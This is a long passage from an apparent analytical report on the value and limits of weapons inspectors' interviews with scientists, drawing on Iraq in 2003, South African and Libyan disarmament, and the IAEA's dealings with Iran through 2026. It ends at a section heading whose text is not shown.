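Seven of the first ten acceptances came in the week before Blix's briefing of 7 March. The earlier three had come just before his visit to Baghdad. Scientists deciding for themselves would probably not have changed their minds in groups just before diplomatic events. The figures seem to reflect how far the Iraqi government was willing to go under threat of war much more than how willing its scientists were to talk.

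Some people still set conditions in March 2003. On 11 March, a chemical researcher asked for a tape recorder, and UNMOVIC called off the interview. It was the fifth interview to have fallen through because of a condition since 28 February. UNMOVIC held nine in the same period.

The fourteen interviews settled little, and although Iraq had finally named people who it said had destroyed its anthrax, the inspectors left before they could question them. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that UNMOVIC had interviewed only a handful of the many people who Iraq said had helped destroy its biological and chemical weapons. He also warned that the regime had cast doubt on the credibility of all interviews. Still, he told Arms Control Today that June, in *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, that he thought interviews would have been the most promising part of the process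 if inspections had continued.

### Why nobody went abroad

The American government wanted inspectors to question scientists outside Iraq, where they could speak without fear of reprisals. Squassoni reports that by the end of December, Iraq had agreed to let weapons scientists leave if they chose to. Yet neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA interviewed anyone abroad.

Gulf News reported that ElBaradei's condition was an assurance from Washington that the scientists could either obtain political asylum or return safely to Iraq. The American government could grant asylum but could not guarantee a scientist's safety in Baghdad while Saddam Hussein was in power, so in practice ElBaradei was asking for visas.

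Blix also objected on principle, saying that the UN was not in the business of enticing defectors or abducting people. His inspectors had no experience of looking after defectors, and Squassoni notes that they had little to offer that would outweigh the government's power over its citizens. Resolution 1441 mentioned family members but did not specify how many relatives a witness could bring, and anyone left behind could still be punished.

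Charles Duelfer, formerly of UNSCOM, argued that inspectors should offer a safe haven to anyone who needed one to tell the truth. He claimed that UNSCOM could have accounted for Iraq's weapons programmes quickly with 100 green cards, which allow foreigners to live permanently in the United States. The Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003, a bill in Congress, would have provided visas for scientists from the weapons programmes. It was still a bill when Squassoni listed it in October 2003, seven months after the inspectors had left Iraq.

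UNMOVIC said in its February report that it was examining the practical arrangements for interviews abroad. On 7 March Blix told the Council that it was hard to rule out undue influence on witnesses inside Iraq, and that he intended to request such interviews shortly. He had to withdraw his staff eleven days later.

Duelfer's idea therefore remains untested. Nobody knows how many scientists would have accepted an offer of asylum, and no one is known to have defected from the weapons programmes during the inspections. His estimate also assumes that governments would have believed the scientists. As it turned out, an honest witness in 2003 would mostly have said that the weapons no longer existed, which Iraqi officials were already saying.

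### What searchers found after the invasion

Blix expected witnesses to speak more freely once the regime had gone. American forces detained and questioned many senior scientists and officials, but by mid-May, according to the Acronym Institute, there were no reports of important leads from them. American forces also detained General Amir al-Saadi, Blix's main Iraqi counterpart, who gave himself up in April and repeated that Iraq had no banned weapons.

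In June 2003 the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, took over the search. It interviewed scientists and detained officials, inspected sites and reviewed captured documents. Duelfer led it from January 2004 and published its main findings that autumn. The Survey Group concluded that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and no direct evidence of a biological weapons programme after 1996.

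The main denials of 2002 and 2003 were therefore true. In its later review, UNMOVIC also judged that Iraq had stopped producing chemical weapons in 1991, and found that its banned activities between 1999 and 2002 were limited to missiles.

The Iraqis had not been truthful about everything. They had assured Blix that their new missiles would stay within the 150-kilometre limit, although one had flown 183 kilometres in a test. In October 2003 David Kay, the Survey Group's first leader, told Congress that detainees and other sources had described work on missiles with ranges of at least 400 kilometres. Iraq had begun hiding that work from UNMOVIC in late 2002. Some of the scientists who refused interviews may have done so to keep this work secret.

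Blix told Arms Control Today that anthrax was the one thing UNMOVIC had come very close to asserting Iraq still had. Members of the biological programme later told the Survey Group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid of the regime to admit it. They hid the disposal from both their own government and the UN, which made Iraq look as if it still had the anthrax.

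Detainees interviewed by the Survey Group could expect prosecution, so they had a reason to deny everything, and the Survey Group found that many senior detainees blamed people who were dead or out of reach. Their denials alone would have been weak evidence. They became convincing because the Survey Group could also search the sites and read the files, and had found no stockpile after more than a year of doing so.

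### Refusal as evidence of guilt

A refusal is evidence of a violation only if people with something to hide refuse more often than people with nothing to hide. In January 2003, everyone UNMOVIC asked for a private interview refused, even though Iraq had no chemical or biological stockpile. The refusal rate could not have been higher if Iraq had been hiding one. The refusals were therefore not evidence that a stockpile existed, although outsiders could not have known this at the time.

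The Iraqi scientists who refused interviews all lived under the same government, so their refusals amount to only one case, however many there were. A refusal might be stronger evidence of a violation in a freer country, where most innocent scientists would agree to talk. Iraq also had a legal duty to cooperate, and Blix could fairly report that its cooperation was incomplete without concluding that it had banned weapons.

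Some American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspections as a sign of concealment. Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, said in March 2002 that Saddam Hussein did not want inspections because "obviously he's got something to hide". Squassoni describes a wider view among sceptics that obstruction suggested or even proved concealment, while cooperation and empty sites offered little reassurance. Interviews could do little to weaken the case against Iraq for anyone who held that view, though they could strengthen it.

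Blix repeatedly warned against treating "not accounted for" as meaning "existing". He later speculated about other motives for Iraq's behaviour. Iraqi leaders may have been too proud to accept more intrusion than the resolutions strictly required, or may have liked other countries to think they still had some weapons.

### The defector who talked freely

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence officers codenamed "Curveball", arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. No minder sat in on his interviews, and the Iraqi government could not punish him for what he said. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented his story to the Security Council as an eyewitness account.

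In 2005 an American presidential commission concluded that he had made the story up, and in 2011 he told the Guardian that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein. Asylum had removed his fear of the regime but also given him a reason to seem important. Any inspectorate that offered visas for information, as Duelfer proposed, would have had to deal with the same incentive.

UNMOVIC had already been looking for the laboratories. It checked for places where they might connect to water and power, and it found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment. Iraqi officials denied that mobile weapons laboratories existed. Al-Saadi told Blix that the risk of a road accident alone would have put him off the idea. After the invasion, American forces found two trailers that seemed to match the story, but the Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly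 for making hydrogen.

Other evidence contradicted al-Janabi. He said that the laboratories drove in and out of a building at a site near Baghdad, but UNMOVIC inspectors who went there in February 2003 found a wall blocking the route. He had also lost his job at about the time he claimed the secret work was starting. American analysts depended on German summaries of his interviews. The CIA did not question him directly until 2004, when he could not explain the wall.

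Before the war, critics had said that UN inspectors were too inexperienced to handle defectors. Others replied that inspectors knew enough about Iraq's programmes to tell which defectors were worth hearing. The wall supports the second view, since a site visit tested a claim that intelligence agencies had relied on for years. Blix said that UNMOVIC visited many sites on tips from intelligence agencies, and that some of these tips came from defectors. It found something at only three sites, and none of the finds was a weapon of mass destruction.

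Hussein Kamel's defection had been far more useful, although Blix points out that the documents it brought to light led to no hidden weapons. According to a transcript that became public shortly before the war, Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. His claim was largely true, but it did not persuade governments.

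## Interviews when a state chose to disarm: South Africa and Libya

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament that the country had built nuclear weapons and had since dismantled them, and he invited the IAEA to check. In December 2003 Libya announced that it too would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and let inspectors in. Unlike Iraq in 1991, both governments wanted to be believed and let their staff talk to inspectors.

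### What South Africa had to prove

South Africa had completed six bombs and made the uranium core of a seventh. All were gun-type devices, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another to set off the explosion. According to *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA Director General's report on the case, the inspectors set out to account for the nuclear material and find out what had become of the other weapon parts, the designs, the factories and the equipment. They also had to judge whether the government's history of the programme was complete, and work out how to detect any restart.

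By the time of de Klerk's speech, inspectors had been visiting the country for 16 months. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material that October. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* points out that the declaration did not mention the weapons and that the IAEA's first report, in September 1992, mentioned no sign of them. The inspectors had privately drawn their own conclusions. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in PNNL's oral history that South Africa had far more enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. He says the IAEA would have had to speak out if de Klerk had not.

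Officials of the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had made the uranium, spent those months helping inspectors while the weapons programme stayed secret. They had no legal duty to reveal it. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, told a conference that the treaty covers only what a state does after it joins. Experts in a cooperative state can therefore answer questions for over a year without revealing the most important fact.

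### Rebuilding the uranium account

An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of product rich in uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a large amount of depleted uranium that contains less of it. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so the amount that goes in should equal the total in the product, the depleted uranium and any losses. If South Africa had kept back some bomb material, the declared outputs would have added up to less uranium-235 than went in.

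In 1992 the figures for the pilot plant that had made the bomb uranium did not balance. Stumpf explains that they were hard to reconcile because of the depleted uranium. More than 270 cylinders of it held far more uranium-235 in total than the enriched product did, but because it had little value, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or measured them precisely. For example, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium would shift the balance by 10 kilograms. A more advanced bomb that South African engineers planned but never built would have used about 25 kilograms of enriched uranium.

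According to the IAEA report, the inspectors closed most of the gap by going over the plant's history with its officials and re-examining in detail the records from particular periods of operation and shutdown. One such period began in August 1979, when, according to Stumpf, a runaway reaction between the uranium gas and hydrogen stopped the plant. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Without an explanation, inspectors could suspect that the plant had been producing in secret during those nearly two years. Technical reports from the plant also described chemical losses specific to its gas mixture and construction materials.

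As a second test, the team worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. Former inspectors told PNNL that they reconstructed 15 years of operations with hand calculators, and could do so only because the South Africans had broken the rules by keeping the old records. To rule out forgery, the inspectors took samples of the records, and agencies in several countries, including the FBI, dated the paper and ink and all reached the same result. One inspector said he had never doubted the records. After a while he could recognise each record-keeper's habits, which he didn't think anyone could fake.

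Inspectors could therefore check staff statements against logs written years before the IAEA asked to see them. By September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa had declared about as much highly enriched uranium as the pilot plant could have produced.

The conclusion left some questions unresolved. The figures for a second, larger plant, which made reactor fuel, still did not balance. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental devices, because the staff thought of it as ordinary metal. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

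### Asking about bombs that no longer existed

Inspectors had fewer documents about the weapons. De Klerk ordered the programme's documents destroyed on 17 March 1993, and the destruction was officially complete on 23 March, the day before his speech. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear weapons engineer on the IAEA team, says in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that staff were still burning papers on the day of the speech.

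Staff had kept log books on how each weapon was built, handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and some of the parts. Inspectors compared the identification numbers and found they matched. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could follow written Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking the papers. They could not cross-check the records for the first bomb, a demonstration device, because nobody had recorded how it was taken apart.

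The IAEA compiled its history of the programme from these records, official documents and interviews with the main staff at each site. IAEA employees are not supposed to learn how to design a bomb, so the IAEA and South Africa agreed that Kelley, the only one with the necessary clearance, would conduct every interview that revealed design details. Kelley recalls that some inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons pressed for those details anyway. He could not share the designs with the IAEA either, so he gave its Director General a summary of his findings instead. Kelley (2023) estimates in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the weapons investigation took about 30 person-days in the field, compared with hundreds for the uranium.

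Some staff could not explain what inspectors found. Kelley describes a measurement laboratory where polished steel blocks with the exact dimensions of the bombs' uranium parts lay on a shelf. The manager said they had been there when he arrived and that he didn't know what they were for, but an inspector with weapons experience could recognize them. Kelley took the blocks as a sign that the destruction had been careless, and he does not suggest that anyone was hiding them.

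Accounts of the programme's progress also differ. Stumpf told his audience that after the first deliverable device in December 1982 the others followed "at an orderly pace" of less than one a year. The IAEA had already reported in 1993 a gap of more than four years before the first fully qualified weapon, which it attributed largely to rigorous safety and security testing. Kelley says that a dummy test in about 1982 had revealed a serious safety defect, and that the programme did not deliver a usable weapon until 1988. The disagreement suggests that officials who had disclosed an entire arsenal might still play down an embarrassing problem, though it does not affect the number of bombs.

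Such points would now be hard to settle from the interviews. After the cross-checking, inspectors and South Africans burned truckloads of the programme's records in the desert so that nobody could use them to build a bomb. The IAEA then lost most of its own files on the visits. Some turned up in 2008, and a clerk destroyed them. Kelley's account rests largely on his memory, and he is partly assessing his own work.

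The government had also barred inspectors from asking about the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the bombs. It barred questions about foreign suppliers too, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley says that these limits did little harm and that people occasionally ignored them in private conversation. But according to South African History Online, some researchers still question whether the government disclosed all its highly enriched uranium and any foreign technical help. The interviews can do little to answer the question about foreign help, because the IAEA had agreed not to pursue it.

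### Libya's disclosures

Libya began secret talks with the United States and Britain in March 2003, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004). That October, Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of uranium centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had supplied his country's bomb programme and then sold the technology abroad.

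Kelley says that Western intelligence agencies already knew a good deal about Libya's dealings with Khan. Libyan officials still surprised them by revealing drawings and instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Officials in Libya and South Africa volunteered nothing else as important that foreign intelligence had missed.

The officials said the drawings were an unsolicited gift and that nobody had looked at them or made plans from them. The IAEA sent two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, who had one day with the drawings before the documents went to the United States and Britain. They listed the machine tools and explosives that Libya would have needed to build the device, then looked for them at about 20 sites, including universities, missile factories and explosives plants. In the missile factories they found furnaces that Libya could have adapted to melt enough uranium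 for a bomb, but no sign that it had started to make one. They judged that Libya's denial of weapons work was largely true. But their search for equipment could not show whether anyone had read or copied the drawings.

Libya's statements about centrifuges were easier to check because inspectors could compare them with equipment in storage and the intercepted cargo. The Acronym Institute reports that Libya told the IAEA it had dismantled and moved some machines in April 2002 "for security reasons". Libya also said that it had received two centrifuges of another type in September 2000 and then ordered 10,000 more. Parts began arriving in large quantities in December 2002, and a year later Libya had a considerable number, mainly casings.

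Suppliers provided another check because the inspected state did not control their evidence, as with the companies that sold growth medium to Iraq. Investigators found that a Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, had been making centrifuge components, which were exported under false documents as ordinary machine parts. The IAEA had missed the factory because it handled no nuclear material. But Libya was only a customer, and its officials could not be expected to know everything about the network's other buyers.

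Conversations also helped inspectors understand how Libya's missile and nuclear programmes were related. The programmes' managers knew one another but quarrelled over money, and some nuclear staff walked out of meetings with the missile staff. Kelley thinks this rivalry helped inspectors map the two programmes, which were largely separate.

### What Libya held back

Libya refused to give weapons inspectors any of the political documents they requested, and it withheld financial records too. Kelley believes officials were mainly hiding evidence of corruption. He may be right, but without these records inspectors could not check what officials told them about who had authorised the programme and how much it had cost.

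The two engineers also had little independent information about where to look. No government briefed them on the Libyan programme, and every site that Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli. They heard rumours of North Koreans at al-Kufrah, far to the south-east, but did not consider this a serious concern. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), several issues still needed clarifying in June 2004. Kelley says Libya's cooperation "stopped quickly" after the United States and Britain agreed that it had made great progress and after sanctions were lifted.

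Libya had also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared more than 20 tonnes of mustard agent. After Muammar Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, the new authorities reported chemical weapons that his officials had not declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visited in January 2012 and confirmed the find, which included several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells. Gaddafi's officials seem more likely to have hidden these weapons than to have overlooked them, since armies usually keep track of their most dangerous ammunition.

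The shells show that a government can give up most of its weapons, earn praise for its openness and keep some back. Different officials ran Libya's nuclear programme and different inspectors checked it, so the shells do not show that Libya lied about that programme.

### Why the two governments behaved differently

Both states let inspectors visit almost every site they asked for, but inspectors had more freedom in South Africa. They hired their own cars there and chose their own hotels. In Libya they travelled in government cars with government drivers, and the organisation that ran the weapons programme helped choose the sites. Kelley considers surprise visits virtually impossible under such conditions.

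South Africa also had stronger reasons to tell the whole truth. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) estimates that about 400 people worked directly on the programme over 23 years. With that many potential witnesses, hiding a bomb would have been hard. De Klerk's government also expected to lose power soon, and its successor would inherit the staff, the sites and any surviving files. The African National Congress (ANC), which won the 1994 election, had been suspicious of the disclosure, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. It also had good reason to expose a lie by the apartheid government. In 2004, with the ANC in power, the IAEA returned to the main sites, interviewed staff again and found no sign that the programme had survived.

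Gaddafi expected to stay in power, so he had less reason to fear that a successor would open his files. His rewards also came early. In March 2004 the IAEA's governing board found Libya in breach of its safeguards agreement, but it reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting it. Such leniency gives other states a reason to confess. But once sanctions had also been lifted, inspectors had little to offer for further answers.

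Even in South Africa, former staff could not speak freely. In March 1994 sixteen of them threatened to sell secret information unless they got better redundancy terms, and the state arms company obtained a court order to stop them. Such orders help prevent the spread of weapons, but they could also discourage witnesses from contradicting the government's account.

### Do interviews work only when they are least needed?

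A sceptic could argue from these cases that interviews succeed only after a government has decided to tell the truth, when inspectors need them least. The timing supports the first part of this argument, since South African officials discussed the weapons with inspectors only after de Klerk had announced them, and Libyan officials became less helpful once their government had what it wanted.

The second half is weaker, because an honest government also needs a way to prove its honesty. South Africa's uranium figures did not balance, and from the records alone, the discrepancy could have meant hidden bomb material. Without officials who could explain how the plant had run, the suspicion might have lasted for years. Stumpf complained that foreign pressure during the investigation could have derailed South Africa's disarmament in other circumstances. Inspectors also found unexpected traces of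 highly enriched uranium at a site for testing explosives. The source was a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium. Someone who did not know how the programme worked could easily have missed this harmless explanation.

The argument also assumes that inspectors can tell when a government has decided to be truthful. In 2004 Libya seemed to have done so, and it was largely truthful about its nuclear programme. To learn the truth about its chemical weapons, inspectors needed a witness who would contradict the official declaration, and none is known to have come forward while Gaddafi was in power. South Africa similarly talked openly about its bombs but not about its suppliers. Good answers about one programme are therefore weak evidence that a government's officials are telling the truth about another.

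## The IAEA's requests to interview Iranian nuclear scientists

The IAEA uses the term "possible military dimensions" for suspected nuclear weapons work in Iran, meaning undisclosed nuclear activities that involved military organisations, including the development of a missile warhead. The IAEA grew more concerned about such work from 2002 and gave its final assessment of it in December 2015. Iran always denied having tried to build a bomb, so inspectors could not expect its officials to take them through the history of a weapons programme, as South African officials had done. Inspectors asked to interview particular people, and Iran decided which of them they could meet.

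### Why the inquiry needed people

Much of the suspected work would have left inspectors little to sample, because it consisted of calculations or of explosive tests in which other metals stood in for uranium. The annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2011) describes information from member states that senior Iranian officials issued a "halt order" in late 2003. Staff stayed on to write up what they had achieved. Equipment and workplaces were then cleaned or disposed of, so that little remained to show what the work had been.

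Inspectors also had trouble knowing where to look. Iran let them visit the Parchin military complex twice in 2005, and they picked out areas of interest from satellite images. None of those areas included the building where the IAEA later believed Iran had installed a large chamber for explosive tests. Someone who had worked at Parchin could have identified the building for them.

Iran announced a policy of full disclosure in October 2003 and let inspectors interview some individuals, including people who had worked on its centrifuges. The IAEA could compare their accounts with those of members of the Khan network, which had sold Iran the centrifuge technology. In April 2006 the two sides' accounts still differed on the events that led to an offer in the mid-1990s. Iran was much less willing to let inspectors question people with links to the military.

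### The two heads of the Physics Research Centre

Iran founded the Physics Research Centre in 1989 at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran. It told the IAEA that the centre prepared for nuclear attacks and accidents and advised the Ministry of Defence. But the centre had also tried to buy dual-use equipment that could be used to enrich uranium. By early 2004, Iran had cleared the whole site, saying it was returning the land to the city. Starting that year, the IAEA asked to interview those involved in the purchases, including two former heads of the centre.

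In January 2006 Iran said that some of the equipment had been meant for a technical university where one of the two was a professor, but it refused to let inspectors meet him. The IAEA (2006) told its board that it needed the interview to understand what the equipment was for. On 4 February the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. Three weeks later, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department met the professor in Iran. The IAEA did not report who else was present.

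The professor said he had used his expertise, his contacts and his office at the centre to buy equipment for the university. He did not know what research his colleagues there were doing. The IAEA first reported him as saying that various departments had used the equipment, which included lasers and vacuum equipment. Within ten days, Iran objected that none of it had been bought. In its April report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006), the IAEA wrote that the centre had bought the vacuum equipment but had only tried to get the rest. An agreed record of the interview might have prevented the confusion.

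Iran still refused to produce the other former head. The IAEA's next report, issued under the same title in June 2006, said inspectors had found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium on equipment at the university. Iran replied that nobody had acquired or used the equipment for nuclear work. The IAEA said the finding made its request to interview the other former head more important.

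The IAEA eventually explained the particles without him. Iran said that equipment used to repair a contaminated pump at another Tehran laboratory had gone back to the university and spread the contamination there. Inspectors interviewed the people who had repaired the pump, examined it, and compared the uranium with samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts. The IAEA found Iran's explanation "not inconsistent with" its own information and dropped the issue by February 2008. These interviews with people who had handled the equipment helped Iran.

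The IAEA's 2006 reports did not name the centre's former head. The Security Council identified him as Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in March 2007, when Resolution 1747 put him on a sanctions list and froze his assets. His entry described him as a senior defence scientist and former head of the centre, and said that the IAEA had asked to interview him but Iran had refused. The entry included the refusal even though it was presumably his government's decision.

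### The 2011 annex

In November 2011 the IAEA published its evidence in detail. The core was the "alleged studies" documentation, more than a thousand pages that one member state had supplied. More than ten states had added other material, such as purchase records and details of suspects' foreign travel.

Fakhrizadeh was central to the account. According to member states, he had been executive officer of the AMAD Plan, the suspected weapons programme that ended with the halt order. The IAEA traced his later career through a successor organisation and a defence university to a new research body that he was running in 2011. Such movement tracking can show that a scientist runs an organisation, but not what work it does. In 2011 the IAEA was concerned that some weapons-related work had resumed under him. In 2015 it concluded that the activities after 2003 had not been part of a coordinated effort.

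The IAEA also reported direct discussions with several people who had been involved in relevant activities in Iran. The two it described were not Iranian officials and did not need Iran's permission to talk:

- A member of the Khan network told inspectors in 2007 that Iran had received design information for a nuclear explosive. They came away worried that it might be more advanced than the drawings found in Libya.
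- A foreign explosives expert had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. He confirmed that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, which the IAEA had also established in two other ways. His stated purpose was to help Iran make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives, and he had also lectured there on the physics of explosions.

The expert's publications also helped inspectors confirm the size of the chamber at Parchin, which was built to contain the explosion of up to 70 kilograms of high explosives. But the interview mainly established that he had been in Iran. Iran later confirmed his presence and maintained that he had worked only on diamonds. Inspectors still had no Iranian colleague of his who could say what else he had been asked to do.

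### The 2015 roadmap

On 14 July 2015, Iran concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers and signed a "road-map" with the IAEA for settling the inquiry by the end of the year. Iran would answer in writing, the IAEA would send questions, and experts from both sides would meet in Tehran. The published text does not give the IAEA a right to interview named individuals, although two separate arrangements stayed confidential.

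The meetings took place on seven days in September and October. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) does not name the Iranians who attended, and it does not record a meeting with Fakhrizadeh or a refusal to make him available. Expert meetings like these are a poor substitute for private interviews.

Inspectors found problems when they checked some of Iran's answers. Iran said it had developed fast-acting detonators to prevent accidents with explosives. In 2014 it listed five such accidents, but the IAEA found they were from the wrong period and were unrelated to the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more. These were from the right period, but at least one did not appear to involve a detonator.

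Iran also said that the suspect building at Parchin had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Inspectors found no trace of explosives or their ingredients in the samples, and the chamber was gone. Since the IAEA first asked for access in 2012, Iran had refitted the building and demolished five others nearby. The IAEA wrote that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything there.

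On other subjects, Iran offered a document or declined to talk. When inspectors asked about published calculations of how neutrons behave, Iran said they were based on one person's work and showed the inspectors his doctoral thesis. The IAEA noticed that some wording and figures in the Iranian publications matched the secret weapon studies that member states had described. It did not report meeting the thesis's author, whom it could have asked about the overlap. Iran refused to discuss its modelling of high explosives because of the connection with conventional weapons.

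The IAEA nevertheless assessed that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and had done some computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It had no credible indications of relevant activity after 2009. Its board adopted a resolution on the assessment on 15 December, as World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015), and closed the item.

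The IAEA had divided the inquiry into 12 areas. It had received no new information since 2011 on three of them: procurement, preparations for a nuclear test and the warhead's firing system. On a fourth, fitting the warhead to a missile, it had confirmed only that two workshops existed. A programme manager could have helped most with subjects like these, if he had been willing to.

### Iran's reasons and the replies

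Iran objected mainly on legal grounds. In a March 2006 letter, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 7 March 2006 received from the Permanent Mission* (2006), Iran argued that interviews went beyond both its safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol, and that member states would have to negotiate any further authority for the IAEA. It added that every concession had led to another request, and asked where the limit was.

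At that time Iran had a good case that no rule covered interviews, and the IAEA had come close to conceding this in its own requests. But in June 2010 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1929, which obliged Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to any "persons" the agency requested. Iran could still dispute the Council's decision, but it could no longer argue that no rule applied. Resolution 1929 lapsed when the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016.

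In a 117-page reply in 2008, Iran also called the evidence forged and the allegations fabricated, though it acknowledged some of the names, places and organisations in the documents. It pointed out that the files were electronic and so easy to alter. By then, according to Arms Control Today, Iranian officials were arguing that they had no further obligation to answer questions about the studies.

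The IAEA replied that the documents were too numerous, too complex and too consistent with one another to be a likely forgery. Evidence from 2015 supported this view. Iran confirmed much of the information about the organisations, and the two workshops matched their descriptions. Some details turned out to be weaker than they had seemed. The IAEA judged that one process for making uranium salts was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. An interview with the engineer might have shown whether this process was a poor forgery or the engineer's own poor work.

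Iran's argument that interviews would endanger its experts became stronger after assassins began killing Iranian nuclear scientists in 2010 and officials accused inspectors of exposing their names. The 2011 annex named Fakhrizadeh and the site where he was said to work, and the IAEA made it public ten days after completing it. But his name had been on the Security Council's list since 2007, so refusing an interview did not keep his identity secret. In the road-map, the IAEA promised to keep taking Iran's security concerns into account. It had no way to guarantee that a scientist wouldn't be followed home from a meeting, even if it protected the notes.

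### What a long refusal shows

From 2006 at the latest, Iran refused to make Fakhrizadeh available to the IAEA for interview, and assassins killed him in November 2020. Neither the 2011 annex nor the final assessment records a meeting with him. The IAEA concluded that the programme he was said to have led had existed, so Iran's refusal coincided with real concealment. But in Iraq in 2003, scientists refused interviews about chemical and biological stockpiles that no longer existed.

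Iran let inspectors meet one former head of the centre but not the other, Fakhrizadeh. Its legal objection applied equally to both, so something else must explain the difference. The reason may have been Fakhrizadeh's senior role in conventional military research, since most governments would hesitate to let foreigners question such a person, whatever he had done in the past.

How strongly a refusal suggests weapons work therefore depends on how often a state without such work would also refuse. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of weapons work is 50 per cent before anyone asks to interview such a scientist, and a state hiding weapons work would refuse 95 per cent of the time. If a state with no secrets would refuse 20 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of weapons work to about 83 per cent. If the alternative is a state guarding conventional military secrets,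 which would refuse 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to about 54 per cent. The second comparison is closer to Iran's situation.

If the same government keeps applying the same policy, another refusal adds little evidence unless circumstances have changed. After June 2010, Iran was legally required to make people available for interviews and faced worse consequences for refusing, which should have made an innocent state more willing to agree. But the assassinations of scientists, which began the same year, gave an innocent state a better reason to refuse. It is hard to say which change mattered more.

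Records later provided some of the information that witnesses had not. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on the weapons programme from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel's prime minister presented it that April, and the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 assessment the next day. But inspectors later investigated several undeclared sites. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that three of them, including Lavisan-Shian, had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

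### Access since the strikes

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two weeks after that report, and the United States joined in bombing Iran's nuclear sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities were hit again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). An interim accord between the United States and Iran in June 2026 did not bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

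By November 2026, the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr power plant since the June 2025 strikes. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the IAEA could not verify what had become of Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. The agency had also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the strikes. Inspectors had been due to visit it on the day the bombing began.

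Iran said it remained committed to its safeguards obligations, but told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

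The current demands centre on the bombed sites and the missing information about uranium, and interviews with scientists do not appear to be a prominent part of them. However, the legal basis for requesting interviews may have returned, because on 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered a clause of the nuclear deal that restores the old Security Council resolutions, including the one that covers access to persons, after 30 days. Iran, Russia and China reject the move as invalid.

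The United States has meanwhile tried to reach insiders without Iran's consent by offering up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. Liechtenstein reports that Iran complained about the offer in a letter to the IAEA and stressed that information from inspections must stay confidential. The reward may persuade an insider to come forward, but it also gives Iran another reason to distrust any scientist who agrees to talk to inspectors.

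## Coercion, killings and defection

Governments have punished their own scientists for talking to foreigners, and foreign governments have killed scientists for what they know. Other scientists have fled abroad with their knowledge. Fear of punishment at home mainly distorts what scientists tell inspectors. Killings and defections also make governments less willing to let inspectors meet their experts at all. The evidence is limited to individual cases, nearly all from Iraq and Iran, and can't show how many scientists talked to outsiders without being harmed.

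### Punishment at home

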